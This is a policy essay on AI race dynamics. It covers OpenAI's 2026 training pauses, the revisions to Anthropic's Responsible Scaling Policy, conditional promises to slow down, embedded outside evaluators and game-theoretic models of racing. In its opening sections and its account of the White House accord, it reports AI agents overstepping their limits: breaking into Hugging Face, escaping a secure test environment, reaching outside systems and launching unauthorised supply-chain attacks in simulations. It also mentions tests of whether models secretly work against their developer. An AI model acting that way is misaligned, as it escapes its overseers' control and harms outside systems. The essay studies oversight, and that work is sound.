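OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are closer to the kind of choice that the argument about capital concerns. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

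OpenAI would not say when the two-week pause in its largest training run began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the company had not paused all research, training or products. OpenAI kept its chips and continued to serve customers, so the pause freed few resources that rivals might have used.

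OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The new safeguards may set OpenAI back more than the pause did. The pause lasted two weeks, or about 4% of a year. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it monitors. If the number of chips for the monitored work and the monitoring is fixed, the work itself gets about a sixth less compute for as long as the monitoring continues.

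Rivals did not visibly stop. Anthropic made a new model, Fable 5.1, generally available on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, according to mythos.one's user guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anthropic had probably been working on the model for months, so the release is not evidence that it took advantage of the pause. Eleven days after the release, Amodei publicly called for the whole field to slow down.

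On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again halted training of its newest models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company's agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend and that August's security improvements had not been enough. OpenAI would resume training only after adding more safeguards and expected that it might have to stop again, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. That week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

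Without the pauses, OpenAI would probably have had its next models somewhat earlier and trained them with weaker security. The main benefit of pausing was therefore a lower chance of another accident in OpenAI's own systems, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did meanwhile. The second escape suggests that the first pause reduced this risk less than OpenAI had hoped. Three days after the second announcement, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

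## Can one developer's public commitment change what its rivals do?

Anthropic didn't tell the public in 2022 why it was holding Claude back, so its rivals had no promise to respond to. When a developer makes a public commitment, its rivals may come under pressure to copy it, or worry less that the developer is racing in secret. Easing that worry matters in models of AI races where firms hide their progress. A developer can also make its promise to slow down conditional on its rivals doing the same, which changes what they gain by racing.

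### Promises that depend on rivals

Suppose two developers can each race or slow down. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Without promises, both race, because racing gives each a better result whatever the other does. Now suppose one developer binds itself to do whatever its rival does. The rival can then either slow down and get 3 or race and get 1, so it slows down. The developer that made the promise takes little risk, since it never has to slow down alone.

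A developer's promise to slow down if its rival does can change the rival's behaviour only if the rival prefers a slow race to a fast one, believes the promise, and knows that the developer can see whether it has slowed down. If both developers make this promise, both can keep racing without breaking it, because neither has slowed down first. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause on the condition that every competitor joined, but no developer paused.

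A developer's promise to slow down only if all its rivals do is less likely to take effect the more rivals it has. If it has four, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41% (0.8⁴).

### Safety frameworks after September 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to give serious help with biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place, and would pause training or delay release until it did. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had developed the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of their own standard would embarrass them.

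Anthropic also wanted its policy to lead rivals to publish similar ones. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes of its policy. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams and Freund, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such documents.

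This is the best evidence for what Amodei calls the race to the top, but Anthropic's example was only one cause. Karnofsky and METR were also promoting the idea, and the British and South Korean governments asked companies for safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Anthropic, more than 16 companies had committed to such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Some of them would probably have published one without Anthropic's example.

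Amodei thinks the pressure works through recruiting. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits, though that would serve Amodei's purposes just as well.

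Developers also added terms to their frameworks that let them relax their own safeguards. Anthropic's first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The looser second version, from October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the United States government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other organisations did. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

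Each clause is reasonable by itself, since a developer's safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But together the clauses are fragile, because one careless developer can give all the others permission to relax their safeguards, and each that does so strengthens the case for the next.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The main reason given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused and the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.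 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

This is close to the claim that capital makes one developer replaceable, although Anthropic doesn't mention capital or estimate how much of its work rivals would replace. It says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast rather than because a pause had failed.

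Anthropic had other reasons for changing its policy that would apply even without rivals. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests couldn't show that the models were safe, but passing wasn't enough to show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause.

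Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to put in place. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined a level of security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model, but describes that level as "currently not possible". A developer that promised to pause until it reached that level might never resume.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a list of what it will do regardless of what its rivals do. It will keep the protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. The goals are not binding, and some were easy. By 2 April Anthropic had met two of them, including one to launch a set of ambitious security projects.

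Anthropic will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It can still justify going ahead partly by pointing to the danger from other developers' models, but it has to explain how its own models compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

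An appendix to the new policy contains the promises that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Compared with the second version of the policy, they work roughly like this:

| Situation | Second version | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Wait for adequate safeguards | Wait for them while the lead lasts |
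| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Wait for adequate safeguards | Wait until Anthropic's are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival lacks them | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to wait |
| Anthropic can't tell | Wait for adequate safeguards | Anthropic uses its judgement |

Under a further clause, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

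Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead makes sense, because a developer can delay the frontier only by as long as its lead. Anthropic has in effect promised to use its lead for safety if it needs to. But the promise takes effect only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that evidence is hard to get because developers hide their best work. Anthropic could hardly have had it when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which OpenAI matched within weeks.

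Anthropic has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. The second version of the policy also let it relax in that case, so the largest change is in the last row. Anthropic used to hold back unless it had reason to think a rival was being careless, but now it goes ahead unless it has strong evidence that it is well in front or that every close rival is careful. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal, saying that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and lower it if others didn't match it, and now starts from a lower one and raises it if they do.

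The appendix was still in the policy in July 2026, when Anthropic issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic went back on its promise to pause, and that this will make it harder for developers to coordinate with each other and with governments. He is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose whether to pause, and doesn't think it should have paused merely because it had once said it would. He objects because people relied on the promise, for example when deciding whether to work there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

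People at Anthropic have conceded part of this. Drake Thomas, an employee who thinks the new policy is better, says the company and many of its staff, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the old commitments sound so firm. In the discussion under his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replies that he had always expected the policies to work by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Hubinger, who once insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear, says people should now put less faith in such policies because he no longer expects them to become regulation.

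A promise influences rivals only if breaking it would harm the developer that made it. Mowshowitz points out that public anger enforced the old policy, and that Karnofsky then treated the anger as another reason to avoid firm commitments. Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely, but it lost little that investors could see, since it raised $65 billion three months later. If a developer can drop its most prominent safety promise and lose no more than that, its rivals have little reason to base their own plans on the next one.

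Mowshowitz also expects the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices, because Anthropic has endorsed the view that cooperation is impossible. He thinks Anthropic's leaders should have been telling the public for years that competition was forcing them to give up safeguards. Karnofsky blames a lack of political will to slow AI down, and one commenter on his post replied that developers could help create that will by saying that a pause is possible and desirable.

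Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They think Anthropic could otherwise have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the escape clause. The second option would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, as Anthropic did. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more, and that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

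Williams and Freund also identify a real loss. If Anthropic had paused because it couldn't make a model safe, the large sacrifice would have shown that it thought the danger was serious, and governments might have acted. Publishing a report that the risk is too high will not have that effect if Anthropic releases the model anyway. But Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and the old promise would never have reassured rivals who thought the same. It seems to have mattered most to recruits and supporters, who took it more literally.

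Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Outside evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down if other developers verifiably did so. Verifying a slowdown is difficult because a company can stop announcing models and keep training them. On 12 September, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei called for the whole field to slow down and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

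Anthropic took only the first of the three steps alone. Amodei considers that step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He says the second step needs government support because some useful forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In the meantime, he wants companies to set voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

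Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Letting the evaluators in took longer. Both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far.

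OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models might secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

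Anthropic's promise influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI delivered a weaker version of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its researchers have, depending on what each assessment needs.

These evaluators could eventually add credibility to a developer's conditional promise to slow down. A METR employee who can see Anthropic's internal systems would probably notice if a training run continued after the company said it had paused it. For now the evaluators check safety practices, because neither company has promised to develop AI at a particular pace.

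### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor would also assess it, and a committee of independent directors would make sure the company fixed any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

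The accord that Trump and tech leaders signed puts no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported that it contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use.

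The accord's most useful feature is its list of signatories. Musk signed, although xAI had been missing from the employees' statement in July. The accord therefore committed even the most reluctant developers, at least on paper, to outside checks only 17 days after Anthropic had proposed a stronger version. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the president had asked the developers to sign, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord rather than Altman's promise.

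### Why slowing down hasn't spread

Rivals have copied Anthropic when doing so barely slowed them down. They published safety frameworks, and some added biological weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI also let in evaluators. These measures make a company more attractive to recruits, customers and politicians even if no rival follows. But a company that slows down shares most of the benefit with everyone and loses some customers to rivals that don't slow down.

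No developer has promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's promise to wait while it is clearly ahead comes closest. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, but it did so to repair its own security, and it had made no promise beforehand that others could have matched. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic offered evaluators, and OpenAI offered evaluators in return. So nobody has tested whether rivals would copy a developer that publicly slowed down to set an example. The record since 2023 shows only that they copy steps that demand less of them.

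Amodei admits to a tension in the "race to the top" strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz is harsher, concluding that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race in capabilities as well as in safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also thinks Anthropic could set the same example from second place, and Amodei agrees that the strategy still works from there, though less powerfully.

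### Amodei's November proposals

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. By November, Amodei was asking those institutions for a law to limit the speed of AI development. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general power to control the pace of frontier development. One version of the speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

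Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. Unlike a conditional promise, a law would bind even the least willing developer, and nobody would have to go first. But Anthropic can't pass a law, and Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit.

Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that its checks would be effective. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or Anthropic couldn't game if they wanted to. Anthropic already has a safety framework written to satisfy California's law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Good reports depend on a company's willingness to write them, and a law is most needed for companies that lack that willingness.

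Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion about its own product while contractually committed to paying for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer and country joined. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if others did, but Amodei still opposes a pause, so a rival willing to stop completely can't tell whether Anthropic would stop too.

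## What would be gained and lost if one careful developer stopped?

A leading developer that stopped would delay the frontier by about the length of its lead over the runner-up, and a follower that stopped would hardly delay it. The time one careful developer could gain by stopping therefore depends on how long leads last.

### How much time a leader could buy

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The best rival at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169, so:

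Anthropic's lead ≈ (174 − 169) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

By this calculation, if Anthropic had never trained another model, the frontier would not have advanced until mid-March 2027. Anthropic's lead actually lasted about a week. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up.

Nobody trains such a model in a week. The index ranks models that companies have released, but the delay depends on how far rivals have got with models they haven't released, which outsiders can't see. The scores are also imprecise. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of about five and a half months of progress at the usual rate. And the usual rate may be out of date. The record rose by more than 11 points between June and November, about twice as fast as before, and at that speed a lead of five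 points is worth between two and three months. (Some of the rise may come from rescoring, since Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives that model two points more than the earlier table does.)

Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But it leads only at its most expensive setting and ties with its rivals one step down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

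A longer run of releases is more reliable evidence than one week in November. Twelve models set a new high on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and April 2026. Going by the scores in its table, another company took between 16 days and seven months to match each of them, with a median of about three and a half months. By contrast, no other company's model in the table passed GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus, nearly a year later. Stanford HAI saw the same change, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). OpenAI and Google were clearly ahead in late 2022, but no company was clearly ahead by 2025.

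A leading developer that stopped in 2023 might therefore have delayed AI progress by most of a year, though Amodei thinks a pause that early would have made little sense.

A developer that stopped for good would delay only the capability levels it would have reached first. If two developers take turns leading by three and a half months, losing one delays about half of new levels by three and a half months and the rest not at all.

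The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A developer that burns its lead slows down only until its rivals catch up, so it loses its advantage but stays in the race. *Pause For Thought*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a "surgical pause" that starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the lead. In theory a single leading company could do this alone, but the post acknowledges that nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. In early November, for example, Anthropic could have planned a four-month pause and found after eight days that it had used up its lead.

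### A whole country's lead

If every American developer stopped together, the next-best developer would be Chinese and further behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI had passed V4's level eight and a half months earlier.

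The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months. Yet it expects the follower to need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing, presumably because the follower would have less to copy. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal.

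No single developer can gain a year in this way, because another American company would pass it first. It could still gain some time from the same effect. If its American rivals relied on copying as heavily as the AI Futures Project thinks China does, a lead of three and a half months would become a delay of five to ten months. They probably rely on it much less, because they have strong research teams and are already close behind.

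### Fewer ideas and less pressure

Rivals learn far more from some releases than from others. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other companies had been trying similar methods, but they committed large sums only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier advanced by 6 points a year with the older kind of model and has advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models. If OpenAI had kept quiet and every company had therefore stayed with the older kind for another year, the frontier would have been 8 points lower at the end of that year, which is about seven months of progress at the new rate. The delay would probably have been shorter, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had a better reasoning model than o1-mini four months later and must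 have started work on it fairly early.

Releases also pressure rivals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2, after an internal "code red". *AI Roundup 148* reports that Fidji Simo of OpenAI said the extra resources had helped, and also notes that such models take months to train. If Google had held Gemini 3 back, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.2 somewhat later, but it would have trained the model anyway.

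A developer can deny its rivals help without stopping. In June 2026 Anthropic blocked customers from using Fable for frontier AI development, while its own researchers kept using it for that. Anthropic said it didn't want foreign adversaries to erode America's advantage. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports another suggested motive, that a big lead makes a later pause more likely. But a developer usually builds a lead by moving fast, so the pause may only give back the months that moving fast took from safety work.

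### The case for staying

People who want a careful developer to stay at the frontier can accept that its work adds to the danger and still believe the danger would be greater if it left. Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped.

In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky listed a successful and careful AI company among the things that could most reduce the risk. In his view, even basic measures that fall short of solving alignment could improve the odds that the first very capable systems do roughly what people want, so it matters whether the first company to build them takes those measures.

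The case also rests on safety research, which may need the newest models because results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and because capable models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against racing. A developer that stopped would keep its existing models, and Carlsmith notes that it could spend more of its resources on safety. But after a year of progress at the usual rate, its best model would be 14 points behind the frontier, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and the best models of the following summer. It could pay to use its rivals' newer models, but it couldn't examine their internals.

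A developer that stopped could also lose influence over how AI is governed. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it, and people make the same argument about companies. Governments consult the businesses that build the most advanced systems, and a company that has stopped building them can't show its rivals how to test new ones.

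Carlsmith gives an example with numbers that shows how much depends on the rival's response. It concerns two countries, but the reasoning fits companies too. If you build superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If your competitor does, it is 60%. If neither of you rushes, it is 10%. Suppose you would win a race, and that your competitor slows down with probability p if you do. Counting only the risk of extinction:

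risk if you stop = 10% × p + 60% × (1 − p)

The risk from stopping is below 50% whenever p, the chance that rivals follow, is above one in five. If you had only an even chance of winning the race, racing would carry a 55% risk, and stopping would be safer whenever p is above one in ten. The careful developer's advantage in this example is ten percentage points and the gain from a joint slowdown is at least forty, so even a small chance of being followed outweighs the loss. On these numbers, someone who thinks rivals would never follow should stay in the race, provided the developer really is that much safer than they are. Mowshowitz would question that, since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

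### Does a careful developer speed up the field?

One reader objected to Karnofsky's proposal because they thought a careful company at the frontier makes everyone else hurry. The reader guessed that in the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had caused rivals to ship two significant features they would otherwise have left out, and had brought transformative AI three to five months closer. The reader based most of that estimate on the belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. Almost nobody else was then offering the public anything as good, the reader said, so OpenAI could have taken its time if Anthropic hadn't existed.

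Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small. He called it a big leap to conclude that releasing a product some months early would make transformative AI arrive the same number of months early. He argued that OpenAI would have kept scaling up its models if it had held ChatGPT back longer. The companies already in the field had enough money to work at nearly full speed during the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, even without new investors.

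They also disagreed about what attracts investors. If money and talent start to arrive when the excitement begins, and only time limits how fast they come, then ChatGPT's early release brought their arrival forward. If investors respond to how capable the best public model is, the date of ChatGPT made little difference, because GPT-4 was about to impress them anyway. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay in between. The investment figures for 2023 can't settle the question, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart. Karnofsky added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed the attention of policymakers, which matters to anyone who hopes for regulation.

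The critic thought the speed-up would compound, because earlier investment leads to earlier progress and so to more investment. Karnofsky couldn't see how the total speed-up could exceed three months. The releases and demonstrations that attract money would nearly all have happened eventually, and if each comes three months sooner, the last one also comes only three months sooner. Three months seems right as an upper limit, and the total would be smaller if some steps, such as building chip factories, don't happen any sooner.

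Karnofsky considered a change in circumstances more important than any of this. In mid-2022 he had been a good deal more negative about careful AI companies, because he feared exactly this kind of acceleration. By the time he published his list in 2023, ChatGPT was out, the rush had begun, and one more company at the frontier could add little to it. The downside had kept shrinking since, he wrote, though he remained ambivalent. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he had a personal interest in the answer.)

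According to an unconfirmed story, OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot. If true, this would support the critic about 2022. Karnofsky's reason for worrying less is stronger in late 2026 than it was in 2023, because more companies are close to the front. But their number also reduces what a developer could achieve by leaving. If rivals work at full speed whatever Anthropic does, its presence does little harm, and its departure would barely slow AI development. The remaining argument for staying would be Anthropic's effect on how safe the models are, which is the hardest part of the case to measure.

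### Does racing pay?

Katja Grace attacks the assumption behind the whole case, that a developer facing fast rivals does best by going fast. In her 2022 essay Grace starts from an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs each side 1 unit, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth 10. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace next supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. Your expected result becomes:

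| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The −1 is the cost of building, since the equal chances of winning 10 and losing 10 cancel out. Each side's best choice is now to match the other, and if both hold back, neither has a reason to change.

The same payoffs give three different games, depending on the chance of disaster. Below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, and above 90%, holding back is. Between those values, it is best to do what the other side does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up and that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, then once the chance of disaster passes about 8%, holding back is the best reply to a rival that also holds back. The other threshold stays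 at 90%. If the rival builds, you face the same disaster whatever you do, so its size doesn't affect which choice is better.

That is the purest form of the argument for racing, and it assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder separately risks causing the disaster, and the loss is still 100, the threshold for stopping falls from 90% to about 9%. A developer that put its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 10% should stop out of self-interest, even if its rival never will.

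Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and chose numbers that seem to favor racing. In the model, AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work, and even if its AI is safe, the rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the result. Putting all your effort into safety cuts your chance of being first from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work also protects the rival's system.

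Going as slowly as possible is still the best choice in the model. Roughly, you give up an even chance of winning, which lowers the chance of a good result by about 2.5 percentage points because the rival spoils a good result one time in 20. But you also halve a 14% chance of a bad outcome, a reduction of 7 points, so the net gain is about 4 points. By the same rough calculation, racing becomes the better choice if less than about a fifth of your safety work carries over to the rival. A developer that stops to do safety research therefore needs to publish it in a form that less careful companies will use.

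In the spring of 2026 the companies were clearly racing, and Grace compared them to chess champions at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The players may be excellent and serious, but that doesn't show that chess is the way to win. Grace worries that people use the importance of winning to justify risks to everyone else, and to give up on persuading rivals they assume won't change their minds. Writing in Time in 2023, she had compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Her analogy is unkind to careful developers, but it does describe their reasoning. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he will do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

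How bad it would be to come second depends on how suddenly AI advances. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that nobody really won a race for electricity or the car, because the pioneers became rich but everyone else soon had the technology too. On that view, a developer that falls two years behind has somewhat worse AI rather than none. Alexander thinks a race has a real winner only if AI can improve itself past some threshold almost overnight, and that there would then be no time to make it safe. He leaves out an intermediate possibility, in which a lead grows over months, quickly enough to matter but slowly enough for a careful company to use it. That possibility looks more likely now that AI does much of the leading companies' research.

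### Would somebody else really do it?

The case for staying assumes that the rivals' behaviour is known, but Grace's 2022 essay lists valuable technologies that people left alone for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Hardly anyone has pursued human cloning, and that restraint didn't require an explicit agreement between countries. Grace suspects that people who think about AI tend to treat any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited. These examples are weaker evidence about AI in 2026 than they were about AI in 2022, because AI investment now runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year and no one was spending that much on penicillin.

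Others point out that the important advances in AI came from a few people working on ideas that were unpopular at the time. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model when most of the field was interested in other things. If he had chosen a different project, someone else might have had the idea a month later or years later. The same is true of the bet on ever larger models, which many academics doubted. A field can neglect an approach for a decade once it falls out of fashion, as happened to neural networks. Little is known about how much AI progress would be delayed if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. Some people who follow the field guess a year or two, and others guess five to ten years.

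Those guesses were made before most of the money and talent entered the field. Companies now know that scaling and reasoning models work, and a short median lead suggests that several of them can take the next step using known methods. One developer matters more if progress requires a new idea, because nobody knows in advance which company would have found it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a country might be right to race against an opponent that is certain to race, but they deny that a country can ever be certain of this. They add that each side's choice affects the other's, so a country that races because it expects its rival to race is partly creating the rival's reason for racing. A sceptic could reply that some developers don't believe in the danger at all, and Carlsmith accepts this. Such a company would rush forward whatever the others did, and wouldn't want a joint slowdown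 even if offered one.

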